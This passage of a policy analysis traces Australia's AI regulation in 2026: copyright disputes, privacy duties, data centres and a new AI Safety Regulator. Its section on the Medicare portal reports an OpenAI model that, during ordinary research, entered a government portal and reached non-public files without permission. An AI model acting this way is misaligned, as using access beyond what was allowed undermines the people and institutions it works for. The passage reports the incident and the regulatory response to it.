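The department's three priorities did not include disclosure of training data, which the committee had recommended making compulsory (Recommendation 9). This omission weakens the other priorities. A small claims forum, for example, would cut the cost of a case, but an author who cannot find out whether a developer copied a book would have little evidence to present.

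The government's firmest commitment to creators was to refuse a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works for AI training without permission. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced the refusal in October 2025, and the government repeated it in its reply. A copyright group for schools and technical colleges had told the inquiry that Australian law significantly impeded AI development because it has no equivalent of the American fair use defence. The Copyright Agency had answered that developers could license a vast range of content, and that they faced more than 24 copyright cases even under the more permissive American rules.

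The Sheldon committee had not supported an exception either, so its work could have influenced the refusal. But the refusal left the law unchanged and added none of the new duties in Recommendation 9.

Creators increased the pressure in mid-2026 after reports that developers had trained AI models on Australian songs without consent. APRA AMCOS, which manages music rights for songwriters and publishers, led a visit to Parliament, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026). The visitors met the arts minister, Tony Burke, and published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures.

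Two weeks later, on 15 July, the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that no company would be free to train AI on Australian work without the artist's control. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) treats the speech as a pledge to strengthen the law, though Baker McKenzie noted that the government was still consulting on whether creators needed new legislation. Albanese also said that artists should control the price of their work and that "Anything less, is theft". The Sheldon committee had used the word "theft" in Recommendation 8, but creators' groups had been using similar language, and their campaign was a more immediate influence than the committee's 2024 report.

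The recording industry took the speech as a signal to technology companies. Annabelle Herd, chief executive of the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), said, "Now is the time to get on with licensing" (Jenke, 2026, *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*). In its submission to the 2026 joint inquiry, APRA AMCOS said that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years.

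By November some creators thought the government was retreating. In a letter to Albanese, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of groups from film, music, publishing and other creative industries, said it understood that ministers were considering three interventions. One was a statutory licence, which lets developers use works for a set payment whether or not the owner agrees. Another was extended collective licensing, under which a collecting body can license works on behalf of owners who have not joined it. The third was licensing quotas. The coalition said creators would receive a tiny fraction of the value of their work and the market for voluntary licences would disappear.

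The coalition is a lobby group and acknowledged that the government had released no draft law. Its objection to a statutory licence is still strong, because an artist who cannot refuse a use does not control its price. The objection is weaker against extended collective licensing, because such schemes usually let owners opt out. Either model could deliver the payment that the Sheldon committee wanted, so creators are in the awkward position of opposing some of the most practical ways to get it. ARIA also has an obvious stake. Its *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*, released in October, presented ARIA's polling from the research firm RedBridge Group as support for leaving the law alone.

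In October 2026, the joint inquiry wrote to Albanese asking for a review of copyright settings, because developers were training models overseas on Australian content without compensating its creators. Jonno Duniam, the Liberal senator who co-chaired the inquiry, said copyright holders needed control as well as compensation, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In its final report of 24 November, the inquiry recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to receive payment from companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that do not comply. It also called for transparency about training data, as the Sheldon committee had two years earlier.

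Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, pointed out that the joint inquiry did not explain how a payment scheme would work and wanted both stronger copyright and more AI investment. The inquiry's recommendation also seems to miss the problem in its own October letter, since the recommendation concerns training in Australia and the complaint was about training overseas. APRA AMCOS nevertheless welcomed the finding that creators must keep control of their work, in its statement *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*.

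Creators might get an answer from the courts first. On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Bansal observed that a payment scheme assumes training can go ahead at a price, whereas the claimants would argue that it needed consent. The government was still consulting in early December, with draft legislation expected in early 2027. It had therefore started late on Recommendation 10, which dealt specifically with payment for AI output and which the committee had called urgent. It had also not created the duty in Recommendation 9.

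### Automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they largely automate, and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. This only partly meets Recommendation 11, which also included a right to an explanation. Under the new duty, a bank that largely automates its loan decisions must disclose that it does so, but it does not have to explain to an applicant why it refused their loan.

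The government said it was considering the right to an explanation as part of its work on automated decisions in government services. That might be too narrow, because the Privacy Act proposal was not limited to government. The long-delayed second round of privacy reform was on the July 2026 list of priorities.

The privacy notices have little to do with the inquiry. The Attorney-General's Department had proposed reforms in its 2022 Privacy Act review, and a 2024 amending Act imposes the duty. The committee reported only in the last week of November 2024, too late to have had much influence on the Act.

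Recommendation 12 has a similar history, since both of its proposals came from the Robodebt royal commission. The government replied that the Attorney-General's Department was developing the commission's proposed legal framework and had consulted agencies and the public. The framework would include safeguards and transparency requirements, and would cover both AI and older kinds of automation. The government did not mention the proposed monitoring body. Without one, people might again have to find and challenge errors alone, which many of those caught up in Robodebt were badly placed to do. In July the government still listed the framework as something to develop.

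The government also listed the Greens' proposal to restrict fully automated decisions in this part of its reply, but did not respond to it.

### Local capability and data centres

In answer to Recommendation 4, on sovereign AI capability, the government listed the money it was already spending. It included:

- $1 billion for critical technologies, including AI, under the National Reconstruction Fund
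- $362 million in research grants
- $47 million to train graduates in AI and other emerging technologies
- $17 million for centres that help small and medium businesses adopt AI.

These sums are hard to attribute to the inquiry. Government web pages on the first and third programs date from 2023, before the Senate set up the committee, and the page on the adoption centres dates from October 2024. The critical technologies figure also covers much more than AI. Help with adopting AI does not necessarily reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

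The clearest new measure was the AI Accelerator, announced in December 2025, a funding round for partnerships between businesses and researchers. It was due to support projects in 2026 and larger research centres in 2027. The government also said Australia's advantage lay in specialised applications for fields such as healthcare and agriculture, which matches the committee's advice to build on local strengths. The committee had also asked for a focus on First Nations perspectives. The government promised to discuss data sovereignty with First Nations communities and offered adoption advice to First Nations businesses, but did not describe any dedicated support for First Nations AI development.

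On data centres (Recommendation 13), the government was working with the states and territories on voluntary principles for investment and on ways to coordinate approvals. It wanted more construction, and noted that Australia had drawn US$6.7 billion of data centre investment in 2024, the second-highest total in the world. It acknowledged that conventional cooling can use tens of millions of litres of water a year, but relied largely on operators' interest in closed-loop cooling and renewable power. The approach was coordinated, as the committee had asked, but nothing in it would have required operators to follow the principles.

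The government took a firmer line in July, when Albanese said large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and any extra water infrastructure they needed, and put more energy into the grid than they took out. In return, operators would get uniform rules and faster approvals. These duties would form part of the Australian Standards for AI, a national framework he announced in the same speech.

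In November the 2026 joint inquiry also called for national standards on energy and water, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It wanted companies to train frontier models in Australia, subject to conditions, and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. The Sheldon committee had been more cautious about large models and had advised against a government-backed one. Reserved capacity would give local developers some independence without requiring the government to build a model.

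## The return to AI legislation in the second half of 2026

Three and a half months after replying to the Sheldon inquiry, the government promised to legislate on AI. On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, but the law he described was mostly about data centres. The government did not add duties for developers of the most advanced models until November, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered a government health portal without permission.

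### The July standards

In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese (2026) based his case on bargaining power. He argued that AI companies need land, energy and computing capacity, so a country that can supply these can set conditions, but only before the companies build. He pointed to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and asked his audience to imagine the difference if the world had acted on those platforms a decade earlier. The argument works well for data centres, but this bargaining power gives Australia less control over how a model behaves, because a company can serve Australian customers from overseas.

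The standards would turn the data centre expectations that the government had published in March into legal obligations on location, energy and water. The Prime Minister's release accompanying the speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, described a framework for "large data centres and AI training". It mentioned safety requirements only in a list with energy and water. Albanese ruled out trying to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because he thought Australia might then miss out on investment.

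Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department, effective that day, to coordinate the design of the standards and other ministers' related work. He gave it no enforcement powers. He said the government's response until then had been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". The Sheldon committee had made a similar complaint about amending laws one area at a time, but its remedy was a single Act rather than a coordinating office.

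Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, called the announcement a "significant policy pivot" in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. That was true of data centres but not yet of AI models. In August the plan went to National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets state and territory leaders. Their communiqué covered energy, water, land use and conditions on AI training, but included no duties concerning high-risk uses or the safety of models.

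On 20 July, six ministers released the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The first of the five priorities was to legislate the digital duty of care. The others were to consult on privacy reform, pursue AI safety at work through a forum of government, employers and unions, examine options in consumer law, and develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The consumer law work would cover retailers' use of surveillance to set prices and AI agents that shop on people's behalf.

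Fraser thought the priorities sat "uneasily under the umbrella concept of AI safety". He said it would take more than a joint press release to overcome the government's record of delay and fragmentation. His criticism is fair, because the ministers were mostly speeding up existing work and committed to passing a particular law only for the digital duty of care.

### The joint inquiry and the Medicare portal

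Both houses of Parliament resolved on 20 August to establish the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). In the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the Coalition described the committee as its own initiative, backed by the government. The committee's subjects included national security, productivity, data sovereignty and whether existing laws were adequate, a question the government had already answered in the National AI Plan. Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chaired the committee with Duniam.

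Parliament set up the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Medicare incident in September, so the incident cannot explain that decision. According to the government's account in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), an OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June when it entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data on Australia's universal health scheme. It reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said that the model obtained no personal details, and Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, said that the data were aggregated and had since become public. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) called the incident "the hacking of a Medicare database", which could give the false impression that the model had taken patients' records.

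The direct harm was therefore small. But OpenAI did not disclose the incident for more than two months, and the model had apparently been doing ordinary research, with nobody telling it to break in. The government commissioned a rapid review.

In early October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives to the inquiry, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology. He told the committee OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, Xinhua reported.

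Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, Duniam demanded to know why he had not sent it the questions (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

The committee sent Albanese its early advice on the night of 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It said companies that wanted to train models in Australia should have to give security agencies early access to those models. It also called for an immediate review of how the government protected its data, and for an ongoing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

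Pocock, who had sat on the Sheldon inquiry, complained that the Prime Minister's office had vetted the letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that AAP saw a marked-up copy in which a senior adviser suggested changes and wrote "fine" on some of the content. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. The mark-ups make it hard to treat the letter as outside pressure on the policy that Albanese announced a month later, though they do not prove that the committee changed its advice to suit the government.

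### The November plan

On 10 November Albanese announced the AI Safety Regulator, which would enforce new legislation on frontier AI companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every such company that wanted to operate in Australia. EconoTimes lists six duties. A company would have to:

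- maintain security controls while it develops and deploys a model
- manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluation of them
- report incidents quickly
- publish its safety and security frameworks, the documents that explain how it handles these risks
- comply with new standards as the technology changes.

In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White also mentions risk assessments, which would presumably fall under the second duty. Independent evaluation would be the biggest change for Australia, because the AI Safety Institute can test a company's model only if the company agrees. The new regulator would work with the institute.

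The government said the regulator could impose significant penalties but gave no amounts, and it published no estimate of compliance costs. It had planned to bring the July standards to Parliament in early 2027, but it set no date for the November duties and said consultation would come first. By early December, there was no sign of a bill for frontier AI companies.

The government also defined frontier AI companies loosely, saying only that they were developers of the most technologically advanced models. The Productivity Commission had criticised the mandatory guardrails for relying on an unspecified technical threshold, and the same criticism applies here. A fixed threshold could soon cover many more companies as the technology improves, while a relative one could release a company from its duties when competitors overtook it, even if its model was no less dangerous.

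On the same day, the government released the rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The review asked the government to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what people intended a model to do. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government would also consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Another proposal was to examine a "failure to prevent" offence, which makes an organisation liable for not stopping wrongdoing. Such an offence might suit cases like the June incident, where no person seems to have intended the intrusion.

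EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review did not itself create a duty. Criminal liability is much less certain than the six duties, because the government accepted a recommendation to consider it, which commits the government to very little.

The joint inquiry issued its final report two weeks later, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business, the inquiry supported an AI Safety Regulator, noting that the Prime Minister had already announced one, and again asked for a parliamentary committee to monitor AI.

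Kwon had supported mandatory reporting before the government released its plan, and his comments covered only one of the six duties. It is less clear how other frontier AI companies, the unions and the opposition received the plan. The business reaction to the inquiry's report came largely from companies that sell or use software. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several technology executives called the report's recommendations a solid start if the government acted on them. Charlie Farah of Qlik, a data analytics company, welcomed the report's attention to data governance. Simon Crow of the payroll company ADP emphasised consulting staff. He cited ADP research in which 44% of Australian workers used AI several times a week, but only 13% expected it to improve their job responsibilities in the coming year.

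### How the plan compares with Recommendations 1 to 3

| | Recommendations 1 to 3 (2024) | Existing laws (2025) | Frontier plan (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI in any sector; developers of general-purpose models | Anyone whom the relevant law covers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What triggers a duty | A high-risk use, or developing a general-purpose model | Conduct that the relevant law regulates, with or without AI | Developing one of the most advanced models |
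| Who enforces it | No body named | Existing regulators and courts | AI Safety Regulator |

The plan comes closest to Recommendation 3 of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. Both give a developer duties because of the model it has built, whatever a customer later does with it. But the committee wanted to include general-purpose models as a class, which would have covered many that are too small or too old to count as frontier models. Their reasons also differed, as the committee relied heavily on the companies' market power and their use of personal data and creative work, while the government was responding mainly to a security incident.

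The plan addresses Recommendations 1 and 2 much less fully. It does not define high-risk use or set duties for the businesses and agencies that apply AI to people. The government was more specific about enforcement than the committee, which did not name an enforcer for the new Act in its three recommendations.

### A recruitment tool under the three approaches

Suppose a software vendor builds a CV-screening tool on a frontier AI company's language model and sells it to a retailer. The tool gives lower scores to applicants with employment gaps, which disadvantages many women who have taken time off to raise children.

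Under the 2024 proposal, the tool could well have counted as high risk, because CV screening was one of the government's examples. The vendor would have had to test it during development, and the retailer would have had to keep checking it in use. Both would have had to disclose information about the system and show who was responsible for its risks. The developer of the underlying model would have had separate duties under Recommendation 3. Someone would therefore have had to look for problems before an applicant complained, although a tester who never compared applicants with and without career gaps could still have missed this one.

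Under existing laws, a rejected applicant who suspects the tool treated her unfairly can bring a discrimination claim against the retailer. The retailer may have to disclose in its privacy policy that it largely automates such decisions, but it does not have to explain why it rejected her. The AI Safety Institute can advise regulators about such tools but cannot order the vendor to test one.

The November plan would leave those laws in place and add duties for the model's developer, but none for the vendor or the retailer. An independent evaluator might examine the model thoroughly and still miss a bias that came from the vendor's scoring instructions. Unfair scores would not clearly count as a serious model risk or a reportable incident, though the government has yet to define either term. If the vendor switched to a smaller or older model, the new duties might not apply at all.

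The plan would be more useful in a case where the tool could act as an agent and entered another company's personnel files without permission, because the model's developer would then probably have to report the incident quickly.

### Did the Sheldon inquiry influence the change?

The Sheldon inquiry does not appear in Albanese's July speech, the accompanying release, the ministers' five priorities or National Cabinet's communiqué. In the release, the government said the new standards built on its data centre expectations. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, names the same expectations and the National AI Plan as the background to the speech.

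Accounts of the November plan attribute it to the Medicare incident, and White describes the new requirements as the government's response. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions wider unease about hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The timing supports this explanation, because duties on model safety were missing from the July and August plans and appeared after OpenAI's disclosure. But the incident probably widened a policy change that had already begun, since the government had already decided to legislate on data centres and AI training.

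No published assessment seems to credit the Sheldon inquiry with the return to legislation, and Sheldon does not appear to have claimed credit. Fraser traces even the mandatory guardrails, which Sheldon's committee wanted to put into law, to two and a half years of public consultation and expert advice that began before the Senate set up the committee.

The inquiry may still have had some indirect influence. The government had to consider its recommendations to write the April reply, and Pocock was still pressing ministers on AI in October. But if the inquiry had been an important cause, the 2026 plans would probably have included its main idea, a law for high-risk uses. They instead proposed laws for data centres and security duties for a few developers.
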